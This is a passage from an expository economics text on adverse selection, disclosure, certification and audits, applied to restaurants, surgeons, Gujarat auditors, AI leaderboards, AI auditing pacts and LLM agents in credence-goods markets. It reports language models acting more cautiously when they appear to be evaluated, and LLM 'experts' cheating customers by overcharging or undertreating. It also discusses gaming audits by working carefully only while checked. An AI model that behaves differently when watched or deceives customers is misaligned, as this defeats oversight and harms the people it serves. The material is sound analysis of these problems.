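In practice, sellers often disclose nothing. Dranove and Jin (2010) treat the reasons for this as a key theoretical question in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*.

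One reason is cost. Suppose that proof costs 0.1 and that everyone with quality below t stays silent. Silent goods are then worth t/2 on average. The seller at the threshold must be indifferent between paying for proof and staying silent, so

t − 0.1 = t/2, and t = 0.2.

The bottom 20% of sellers stay silent and receive 0.1. If proof cost 0.5 or more, nobody would buy it.

In this example, proof only changes who gets paid what. Every good would have sold without it, and sellers spend an average of 0.08 each on it. A law that forced everyone to disclose would raise this to 0.1. Proof is more useful where hidden quality prevents trade. In the earlier car market, with qualities from 1 to 2, only half the owners sold. If owners could prove quality for 0.1, those with cars better than about 1.17 would do so, the others would sell without proof at 1.30, and every car would sell. After subtracting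 the cost of proof, the average gain per owner would be about 0.217 instead of 0.125.

Buyers may also be unsure whether a silent seller has any evidence to show. Ronald Dye analyzed this case in 1985. If one seller in ten has no evidence, and showing it is free for the rest, the lowest-quality 24% of sellers with evidence can stay silent, and buyers can't tell them from the sellers who have none. If half the sellers have no evidence, the share who can do this rises to 41%.

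The argument also depends on buyers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between a sender with private information and a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted these reactions accurately on average, so those who withheld bad news had good reason to expect to benefit.

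A minority of trusting buyers can keep as many sellers silent as a disclosure cost does. Suppose that proof is free, but a quarter of buyers assume that a silent seller's good is of average quality, and that the price of silent goods is the average of what all buyers would pay. The bottom 20% of sellers then stay silent, just as they did when proof cost 0.1. Their goods sell for 0.2 but are worth 0.1 on average. These buyers might become more suspicious with experience, but people who buy credence goods rarely find out how good their purchases were.

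Hotz and Xiao give another reason why firms may not disclose quality, even when their products are good. Disclosure can make competing products easier to compare, which leads to lower prices. All firms may therefore prefer not to disclose, even if disclosure is free and buyers are skeptical. In that case, a law requiring disclosure can change what buyers know.

### Compulsory grades for restaurants and surgeons

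In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene letter grades for restaurants to display. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and fewer people went to hospital with foodborne illness. Their study became a standard example of successful disclosure, but Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader found in 2019 that the health benefit did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would probably have fallen anyway. Higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens than a drop in illness would be, since an inspector may be reluctant to give a B to a restaurant that barely misses an A.

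Grades can also change whom a provider is willing to serve. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite found in 2003 that surgeons and hospitals responded by operating on healthier patients. They also found that patients and hospitals were better matched but that outcomes got worse for sicker patients, and they concluded that publishing the rates had reduced welfare, at least in the short run.

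Suppose a surgeon treats 90 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and ten who each have a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 1.9%. If the surgeon turns away the ten, the rate falls to 1% without any improvement in skill. The states adjusted their figures for patients' condition, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment leaves out.

### What a certifier gains by revealing little

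Sellers who cannot prove quality themselves may pay a certifier to do it. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

In the earlier example, where quality ranges from 0 to 1, a certifier that reveals exact quality earns the most by charging 0.25. The better half of sellers pay, which brings in 0.125 per seller in the market. If the certifier instead gives the same certificate to anyone who pays, and buyers assume that uncertified goods are worthless, every seller will pay up to 0.5, because certified goods are worth 0.5 on average. The certifier then earns four times as much, although buyers learn nothing about quality. In Lizzeri's model, the certificate may at least guarantee a minimum standard, and competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

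The extreme result depends on buyers treating every refusal as proof of the worst quality. The receivers that Jin and colleagues studied were less suspicious, so a real certifier could probably not charge as much for an empty certificate. But it would still have an incentive to certify more sellers and reveal less about them.

Buyers can sometimes learn more when a test is less precise. In *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022), a profit-maximizing certifier leaves some sellers without evidence, which lets others withhold their evidence and pass as sellers who have none. A regulator who wants buyers to learn as much as possible would choose a less precise test, because more sellers would take it and those with good results would disclose them.

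### Auditors in Gujarat

An auditor also has a reason to go easy on a client who can hire someone else next year. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, and found that auditors under this system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

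The experiment changed the auditors' incentives at a randomly chosen group of plants. These plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians later repeated the measurements at some plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

False reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' skill or character. Because the changes were made together, the trial does not show how much each contributed. Repeating the auditors' measurements may have been essential, since an auditor with a guaranteed fee and no fear of being caught could do less work. Accurate reports also had consequences for the plants because they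 went to a regulator that could penalize polluters.

Letting the client choose which audit to publish can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of passing a bad plant by mistake. If the plant can commission ten independent audits and publish only one, the chance that it gets at least one favorable report is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Choosing which AI scores to publish

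AI developers disclose the quality of their models largely through benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and public rankings. On the ranking site Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses these votes to score each model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed data on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. They found no private tests by academic laboratories. Meta privately tested 27 versions in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4.

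Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to measure the benefit. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The difference was well within the margin of error of about 20 points on each score, but a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from the error. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high on average.

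Private testing also helps a developer find a better model, because real versions differ. In a second trial, two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Fresh votes on the chosen version would remove the part of its lead that was due to luck. They would not help users if the developer sold them a different version, and the site did not guarantee that customers could get the ranked model.

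Developers could also learn what the site's visitors liked from its data, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. As with the surgeons, the published measure improved much more than the quality it was supposed to reflect.

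Unraveling depends on users assuming that unpublished scores are bad, but users couldn't make that inference here because they didn't know which scores existed. Singh and colleagues proposed that every submitted score become permanent and that the site limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Several of them had an interest in the outcome because they worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely. But the experiment with identical copies is simple enough for readers to judge on its merits.

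### Keeping the test secret

Publishing every score still leaves out abilities that the benchmark does not cover. *Strategic Evaluation*, a 2026 conference paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues, studies a developer who knows of important tasks that the evaluator has overlooked. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no incentive to work on anything else.

Keeping the list of tests secret can help because the developer may overestimate what the evaluator is able to test. Suppose an evaluator has tests for mathematics and programming but none for medical advice. A developer who sees the list will neglect medicine. A developer who knows only that the evaluator will pick a task at random may prepare for medicine too, in case it comes up. Truong and colleagues proved that if the developer's expectations about the test match what society needs, this random test gives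 the developer the best possible incentives, even though the evaluator's list is incomplete.

The bluff wears off as the developer sees which tasks come up. In one version of the model, if there are F possible tasks and the developer has seen n draws, the loss to society is at most a fixed maximum multiplied by

n/(n + F).

With 400 possible tasks and ten draws per round, this limit reaches 20% of the maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 40. Using fewer tasks per round slows the leak but makes scores less reliable. The lasting remedy is for the evaluator to keep finding neglected areas and adding tests for them.

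Truong and colleagues simulated this process with tasks based on the results of 48 AI models on an existing benchmark. The worst combination was publishing all the tasks and rarely updating them, which they say is how many benchmarks operate. The simulation assumes that developers respond as the theory predicts, and does not measure how real developers train their models. Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, so a user who relies on one has to trust the evaluator, who may have the same incentives as Lizzeri's certifier or the auditors in Gujarat.

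### Who hires the auditors of AI companies

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed a White House accord on AI in September, have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review compliance by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

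The cases so far suggest that checking works when someone other than the seller chooses and pays the checker, when someone rechecks a sample of the work, when results come out whether or not they are favorable, and when somebody can act on them. The check must also cover what people care about, or it will reward the wrong improvements. The accord meets few of these conditions:

| | Gujarat trial | AI accord |
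|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Random assignment | The company |
| Payment | Fixed fee from a central fund | The company |
| Repeat checks | Other technicians repeated some measurements | None among the published commitments |
| Who reviews compliance | A regulator with power to penalize | A committee of the company's board |

Görgen (2026) objects in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026) adds in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope of their own oversight. A company could therefore honor its pledge by hiring a lenient auditor for a narrow task. Customers and investors might still react to an unfavorable audit if it became public, but the published commitments do not require companies to release their audits.

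Auditors also compete with one another. Clients who cannot judge an audit's quality may choose the cheapest, and some clients may even prefer a superficial audit. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Its author has a business interest in such protection, but the argument is Akerlof's. If thorough and superficial audits earn the same fee, thorough auditors will leave the market.

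*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes similar pressures on the organizations that already assess AI models. Philanthropists and AI companies fund most of this work. The companies also decide who gets access to future models, so an assessor who publishes unfavorable findings may lose access as well as income. The paper warns that competition for contracts from the audited companies could turn audits into rubber stamps. It recommends disclosing financial ties, setting standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, and creating a body to audit the auditors. Many of its authors work for AI assessment organizations, which would gain from more demand for audits.

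Independent auditors are of little use if they cannot see enough of what they are auditing. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Their access would be similar to that of the companies' own risk teams, and they would have the right to publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary information but could not remove a finding because it was unfavorable. Critics told him that evaluators who share an office with the staff would become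 reluctant to criticize them, and that decisions about redaction would be commercial and political. The proposal would improve access and publication, but outsiders could trust the result only if someone independent reviewed the redactions.

Models may also behave differently during an audit. Krywko describes research in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce kept the task the same but varied what models were told about the user. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An audit can therefore give too favorable a picture even if the company hides nothing.

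Auditors also need a standard to audit against. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) list the lack of technical consensus on standards among the obstacles to regulating AI. In Gujarat, a second technician could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Two competent auditors of an AI model may test different things and disagree about what counts as safe, so a repeat audit would reveal less about whether either had been careless.

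Paying auditors centrally would be easier to copy than assigning them at random. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, mostly in a handful of specialized organizations. An expert on biological risks cannot simply replace one on deception, so a lottery would have few suitable candidates to draw from. Central payment would not require more auditors, and the money could come from insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues consider these options promising but endorse none, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

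## Whether adverse selection needs sellers who know

Adverse selection can do damage even when sellers do not know the quality of what they sell, do not deliberately act on what they know, or sell something whose quality can be observed. The familiar story suggests otherwise, because in it the owner of a bad car knows that it is bad, sells it for that reason, and finds a buyer who cannot see the fault.

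### When neither side knows

Akerlof compared his collapsed market with one in which owners know no more than buyers. Quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a buyer values a car at 1.5 times its quality. Both sides expect a car to be of average quality, so its owner values it at 1 and a buyer values it at 1.5. Any price in between suits them both, so every car sells if buyers have enough money. Akerlof noted that the same holds if both sides share an estimate of each car's quality, even if the estimate differs from car to car.

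Some buyers still end up with a bad car, but the price allows for that risk. Akerlof described the market for new cars this way. Some new cars are lemons, but nobody knows which until the owner has driven one for a while, so the information gap arises only after the purchase.

Ignorance therefore unravels a market only if a car's hidden quality is also related to whether it comes up for sale.

### The correlation that does the damage

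Let x be the quality of a car and s(x) the share of cars of that quality that owners offer for sale. Then

average x on offer = average x of all cars + Cov(x, s)/average s.

The covariance, Cov(x, s), is negative when better cars are less likely to be on offer. In Akerlof's example at a price of 1, owners offer half the cars and the covariance is −0.25, so average quality on offer is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The formula contains no term for what anyone knows, and the covariance can be negative for reasons other than owners knowing their cars' quality.

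Suppose owners know nothing about their cars' quality, but richer owners keep their cars in garages, where the cars last better. Richer owners also hold out for higher prices because they don't need the money. If each owner's asking price happens to equal the car's quality, the cars for sale at any given price are the same as in Akerlof's example, and the market collapses in the same way.

Unraveling also requires the mix of goods for sale to get worse as the price falls. If people who drive on rough roads sell their cars more often, whatever the price, the cars on offer are worse than average and sell for less, but the lower price does not drive out the better ones.

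The inefficiency theorem can also be read as not requiring sellers who know the quality of what they sell. The sellers in Greenwald and Stiglitz's model do know, but the gain from a small tax or subsidy depends on how average quality responds to it, not on why.

### A trait that insurers could see

Adverse selection can occur even when the insurer has the relevant trait on file. Finkelstein and Poterba followed their 2004 study of British annuities with *Testing for Asymmetric Information Using "Unused Observables" in Insurance Markets* (2014), which examined 52,824 customers of a large insurer. The company recorded customers' postcodes and no rule prevented it from using them to set prices, but like most of its competitors in the 1990s, it priced only by age and sex.

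Finkelstein and Poterba matched the postcodes to census data on the surrounding wards, areas of about 9,000 people. They estimated that a man who bought an annuity at 65 in 1994 and was still alive in 1998 had a 10.7% chance of dying within five years if he lived in an average ward. The estimate was 9.3% for a ward whose share of professionals and managers was one standard deviation higher. People in better-off wards also bought larger annuities, so the insurer sold more cover to customers who would cost it more, without charging them for the difference.

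These customers may have realized that people like them live long, which Finkelstein and Poterba call active selection. Or they may have bought larger annuities for another reason, such as caution, and happened to live longer, which is passive selection. The market is inefficient in both cases. As with the garaged cars, customers do not need to know their own risk if something else links that risk to what they buy.

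A law that forbids insurers to price on a trait has the same effect. But these insurers had a choice, and Finkelstein and Poterba could only conjecture that they feared a reaction from regulators and customers. British insurers began to use postcodes in the following decade. Adverse selection can therefore occur even when quality is observable, if whoever sets the terms does not use the information.

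### Signals and screens in animals

Signaling requires behavior that varies with quality, but the signaler doesn't have to understand what it is doing. *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen 1990) models males whose quality females cannot observe, so females judge them by how much they put into a display. Grafen proved that, under mild conditions, an honest equilibrium exists if a larger display harms a male, being judged better benefits him, and the harm from increasing the display, relative to that benefit, is smaller for better males. The last condition corresponds to single crossing in Spence's model.

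A male in this model "knows" his quality only in the sense that his level of display can depend on it. Natural selection can produce this dependence, and Grafen writes that consciousness is "neither assumed nor excluded". But if nothing in the male's behavior varies with his quality, his display cannot reveal it.

The waste can be as large as in any job market. In one of Grafen's examples, males begin with a chance of survival between 20% and 80%, and the number of mates a surviving male gets rises with the cube of his apparent quality. By Grafen's formula, the best males display so much that their chance of survival falls from 80% to about 21%, while the worst display the minimum and keep their 20%. The best males still gain because those that survive get 64 times as many mates as the worst males that survive. Biologists still argue about the role of cost. Számadó, Zachar and Penn's *A general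 signalling theory* (2026) explains honest signals by trade-offs rather than costs or handicaps. Neither explanation requires animals to understand what they are doing.

Warning colors can work because of a coincidence. Predators benefit from avoiding bright prey if bright prey taste worse on average, which can happen because nasty-tasting species lose less by being conspicuous. Grafen concludes that "it is the correlation that matters". Bright edible species benefit from the average, as bad cars do. Suppose a bird gains 1 from eating an edible insect and loses 3 from eating a nasty one. If more than three quarters of bright insects are edible, birds do better by eating bright insects, and bright color no longer protects even the nasty ones.

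Screening has a biological counterpart too. *Let the Right One In* (Archetti, Úbeda and colleagues, 2011) describes a small squid that houses and feeds luminous bacteria in a light organ. Their light may hide the squid's shadow from predators. Glowing uses about a fifth of a bacterium's metabolic capacity, and mutants that do not glow grow faster in the laboratory, yet researchers have found only glowing strains in the squid.

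The squid's light organ is rich in enzymes that can turn oxygen into toxic compounds. The reaction that produces light uses up the oxygen first, which protects only the bacteria that glow. Mutants that don't produce normal light are three to four times worse at colonizing the squid. The squid provides conditions in which only useful bacteria thrive, without identifying which ones are useful, much as an insurer's menu of policies leads customers to sort themselves.

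Archetti and colleagues give a version with numbers:

| | Useful bacterium | Harmful bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Its payoff from living free | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Its payoff in an undemanding host | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Its payoff in a demanding host | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Host's payoff if undemanding | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With equal numbers of useful and harmful bacteria, an undemanding host gets 0.7 on average, less than the 0.8 it would get alone. A demanding host loses 0.05 to the toxic conditions and gets 0.95 from a useful bacterium, while harmful bacteria do better outside the host.

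Some ants may use a similar filter. *Formicine ants swallow their highly acidic poison for gut microbial selection* reports that a bacterium from a family that probably benefits the ants withstands their acid better than a pathogen does. But screening deals only with hidden characteristics. *How to assemble a beneficial microbiome in three easy steps* points out that hosts need other mechanisms against hidden actions, such as a partner ceasing to cooperate once it is inside.

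### How honest laboratories can spread bad methods

Institutions can also select for poor quality even when everyone in them is honest. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) models 100 laboratories that never cheat or adjust their methods to get ahead. In the model, journals publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones, and only one new hypothesis in ten is true. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass on their methods, for instance through students who start their own laboratories.

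In a simplified version, careful and hasty laboratories both detect 80% of true effects, but a careful laboratory also finds an effect for 5% of false hypotheses and a hasty one for 20%. Out of 100 hypotheses, 10 of them true, both laboratories get 8 true positives, but the careful one gets 4.5 false positives and the hasty one gets 18. The hasty laboratory also works faster. Over a typical career, if nobody repeats earlier studies, the careful laboratory publishes about 8 findings, of which 36% are false, and the hasty one publishes about 20, of which 69% are false.

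When methods could evolve in the full model, effort fell and false findings multiplied. At the lowest effort the model allows, about 88% of published findings on new hypotheses would be false. Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat one another's studies, and penalized the original laboratory for a failed replication by 100 times the value of a new finding. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly. Frequent replication could make careful laboratories more successful on average, but a few hasty ones always escaped detection, and these had the best records. Their methods spread because the most successful laboratories had the most influence on the next generation.

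For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Jacob Cohen had warned in 1962 that power in psychology was too low. In 44 reviews of social and behavioral research published between 1960 and 2011, average power to detect a small effect was 24%, and it did not rise over time. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that this does not prove their explanation, because researchers who deliberately cut corners would produce the same pattern, and they suspect that both contribute. They also note that common misunderstandings of statistics tend to make positive results more likely, whereas misunderstandings that harm careers are much rarer. Honest mistakes would not favor positive results so consistently unless something were selecting for them.

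### Seventy-nine rounds of approval

An invented example shows how approval can favor errors when nobody knows they are errors. Reviewers approve 90% of good work, 20% of work with plain errors and 95% of work with convincing errors, which looks slightly better than good work. At the start, 70% of the work is good, 29% has plain errors and 1% has convincing errors. In each round, people repeat what reviewers approved, so each kind's share of the next round is proportional to its current share multiplied by its approval rate.

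| Round | Good work | Plain errors | Convincing errors | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% | 69.8% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 84.2% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 90.0% |
| 40 | 89.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 90.6% |
| 79 | 49.4% | 0.0% | 50.6% | 92.5% |
| 120 | 9.6% | 0.0% | 90.4% | 94.5% |

Convincing errors become as common as good work when

(1/70) × (0.95/0.90)ⁿ = 1, so n ≈ 78.6.

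This is selection on observables, in which a process keeps or discards items by a visible feature, whatever their hidden quality. At first it works very well, because most errors are easy to see, and the share of bad work falls from 30% to under 2% in four rounds. After that the share rises while the approval rate keeps rising, so anyone who watched only approval would see steady improvement. The same arithmetic applies whether a company is choosing suppliers or a developer is training an AI system on human approval.

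An audit can reverse the trend. If it catches a share c of convincing errors and never rejects good work, convincing errors decline relative to good work when

0.95 × (1 − c) < 0.90, or c > 5.3%.

An audit must catch 5.3% of convincing errors, so if it examines one piece of work in ten, it would have to detect just over half of the convincing errors in that sample. If the audit also wrongly rejects 2% of good work, the share of all convincing errors it must catch rises to about 7.2%.

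Acting early matters because recovery is slow. An audit that catches 10% of convincing errors reduces them from the start, but the same audit begun in round 79 takes about 90 more rounds to bring them back to 1%.

The threshold applies to each kind of convincing error separately. Suppose these errors are spread evenly over ten subjects, and the audit catches every error in one subject and none in the others. It catches 10% overall at first, well above the 5.3% threshold, but errors in the other nine subjects grow as fast as before. They match good work after 81 rounds instead of 79. The threshold also depends on rewards following average approval. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, where the best records count most, even much more checking did not stop the decline.

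### Disappointment without deception

Selecting by an imperfect measure also makes the selected item look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that someone who takes estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased, because an estimate is more likely to be the highest if its error is favorable.

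*Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some of their simulated figures. The highest-scoring of many identical AI models on a ranking site gets an inflated score for the same reason.

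If all the estimates are equally reliable and the options are otherwise alike, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, although the chooser will expect too much of it. Unequal reliability can lead to a worse choice. Suppose one option is worth zero and the chooser can measure it exactly. Ten others are worth −0.5 each, and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of these ten estimates is about 1.04 on average, and at least one is above zero 97.5% of the time, so the chooser nearly always picks an inferior option. Choosing the highest estimate favors the options that are hardest to measure, even though no seller has misled anyone.

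Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount estimates before comparing them. If true values vary as much as the errors do, an estimate that is 2 points above average should count as only 1 point above. This requires some idea of how large the errors are. A buyer who cannot judge quality even after use can't learn this from experience, because they never find out that a purchase was worse than estimated.

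### What knowledge adds

Sellers who know what they are doing can make this worse. A producer who discovers that convincing errors win more approval can switch to them immediately rather than after 79 rounds. Others can copy that producer without understanding why it succeeds. Smaldino and McElreath note that such copying only speeds up the decline in their model, and that a trick invented by a cheat can spread among people who are not cheating.

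Selection can only multiply errors that already occur, but sellers who know how the work is checked can also create new ones. In the example, if no work had contained a convincing error, none would have spread, but someone who understood the reviewers could have invented one. That person could also find out which subject the audit covers and move the errors elsewhere, or work carefully only while someone is checking. A test based on ordinary mistakes may therefore greatly overestimate how well an audit will work against someone determined to evade it.

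But many remedies for hidden quality also depend on sellers knowing the quality of what they sell. The owner of a good car can pay for an inspection or offer a warranty because he expects the result to favor him. A penalty deters only people who can foresee it and change what they do. Sellers who don't know the quality of their goods have no private information to reveal, and those selling bad goods have no reason to expect a penalty. The penalty then works only by removing bad work after someone has found it.

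None of the three original claims holds in general. Akerlof's chain of departures requires asking prices to vary with quality, and signaling and screening require behavior or survival to vary with it. Nobody has to understand the connection in any of these cases, though deliberate deception does require knowledge. The spread of convincing errors and the optimizer's curse need only a process that rewards what looks good and a measure that is sometimes wrong.

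## Markets in which AI systems are the product or the trader

People often turn to AI systems for tasks they cannot do well themselves, so they also have trouble judging the results. AI-written job applications weakened a signal that applicants send about themselves. When an AI system is the product, or trades on someone's behalf, the quality of the system itself may be hidden. Researchers have tested what happens then by letting people choose among good and bad AI systems, and by having language models sell services to people and to one another.

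### Choosing an AI system of unknown quality

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each. They decided whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A good system was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were bad, depending on the group. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. Participants earned ten pence for each correct answer, whether they or the AI gave it.

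Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw accuracy scores, which, like published benchmarks, were informative but incomplete. All the good systems scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones. Another group of 30 people, who faced nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

Earlier studies suggested that people would get about 55% of these decisions right on their own, so handing over a decision made sense only if the chosen system was likely to do better. The table gives the chance of a correct answer for someone who picks at random from the systems that look best.

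| Bad systems in ten | Names only | Accuracy scores | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | – |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | – |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

The accuracy scores helped people choose better systems but did not change how often they used AI. With three bad systems, participants who saw scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten than those who saw only names. With six, they got 0.8 more right, enough to offset the doubling of bad systems. With nine, the scores made no statistically significant difference.

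Participants handed over fewer decisions when more systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups that saw names or scores, they handed over 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Someone who was right 55% of the time should have handed over every decision when three were bad and none when nine were. Participants' estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved, even though they found out after each decision whether the answer was correct. People who rate AI answers for training often do not get that feedback.

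Akerlof's buyers correctly work out the average quality on offer, so they would not have used AI at all when nine systems were bad. These participants behaved more like the people who bid too much for a company of unknown value. Some may also have handed decisions to the AI to save effort, since a wrong answer cost them only ten pence.

Participants used AI too little even when they had full information. Those who could identify the good system chose it almost every time they used AI, but they delegated only 58% of decisions and got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Hidden quality cannot explain this underuse, because these participants knew which system was good. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI, but they did not test these explanations.

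The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's model. Prices were fixed and no seller could leave, so the market could not unravel. If real customers behaved this way, makers of bad systems would keep more business than the model predicts, and makers of good ones would gain less from proving their quality. The bad systems were also unusually bad. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, anyone who recognized a system that was right 15% of the time could have been right 85% of the time by believing the opposite. Real systems with hidden faults are usually right often enough to be tempting, which may make them harder to avoid.

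### Experts who diagnose the problem and sell the cure

Two other studies used language models as traders in a market for credence goods, where an expert both diagnoses the customer's problem and sells the treatment. Both used a market design from Dulleck and colleagues' experiments with people.

Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. A small treatment costs the expert 2 and cures only small problems, while a big treatment costs 6 and cures both. A cure is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who visits no expert gets 1.6. Experts post a price for each treatment before customers choose. An expert can then cheat by treating too little, treating too much, or charging for the big treatment after providing the small one.

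The studies compared three sets of rules:

- With no rules, a selfish expert always provides the small treatment and charges for the big one. Customers who expect this will pay at most 3, since the treatment works only half the time.
- Under verifiability, customers can see which treatment they got and pay the price for that one. Competition should then lead to prices of 3 and 7. The expert earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat.
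- Under liability, the expert must cure the problem. The expert will still charge everyone for the big treatment, but competition should push that price down to 5.

In theory, every customer trades under all three sets of rules. The total gain is 12 with no rules, because half the customers stay uncured, and 24 under the other two.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) used copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, in both the expert and customer roles. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) did the same with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Both studies varied the expert's instructions, which the customers could not see. The table shows the share of customers who traded when the market opened only once. Claude's figure comes first, then GPT's.

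| Instruction to the expert | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Maximize your own payoff | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Care only about fairness | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Maximize the joint payoff | 0% / almost 100% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

Trade collapsed in eight of the 12 cases with Claude and in five with GPT, partly because experts usually charged more than the treatment was worth to a customer who expected to be cheated. Customers were often right to expect this, because both models cheated when told to maximize their own payoff and also when given no objective. With no rules, Claude experts told to be fair or to maximize the joint payoff mostly intended to treat customers honestly, but they also attracted nobody because, as in the used-car market, customers could not tell honest sellers from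 dishonest ones.

GPT experts told to maximize the joint payoff attracted customers by charging too little. Under verifiability, they asked only 3 for the treatment that cost them 6. A real business could not sustain these prices without a subsidy.

### Human customers and visible objectives

Erlei also ran the market with people in both roles, and then with human customers and Claude as the expert. With no rules, 66% of customers approached a human expert, but only 44 to 50% approached Claude. The market achieved 61% of the possible income with human experts, compared with 37 or 38% with Claude. Under liability, whether the expert was human made no difference, and about 78% of customers traded.

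The AI experts earned more than the human experts, even with fewer customers. With no rules, four human experts together earned 3.2 and their customers 7.4. Four Claude experts together earned between 5.2 and 10, depending on what data they had seen, and their customers between −0.8 and 3.6. Sellers could therefore gain by switching to AI even though the market as a whole would lose. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the instructions told Claude to consider only the expert's payoff, while the human experts were free to pursue other goals.

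In a final experiment, human experts could let Claude set prices and treat customers on their behalf, and most did. Some could also choose Claude's objective. With no rules, 66% of customers approached an expert when these objectives were hidden and 80% when they were visible. With visible objectives, the share who went to a self-interested AI expert fell from 53% to 11%, the share who went to one that maximized the joint payoff rose from 20% to 58%, and the market's efficiency rose from 52% to 74%.

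Showing customers a model's objective commits the seller if the model acts on it, because a seller who chooses an honest model can no longer cheat case by case. The experiment guaranteed that the objective customers saw was the real one. Outside the experiment, a company could publish one instruction and use another, so customers would need someone to check. Companies would be tempted to do this, because with no rules, experts in the experiment earned most when their AI was self-interested and customers could not see this.

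### When customers can come back

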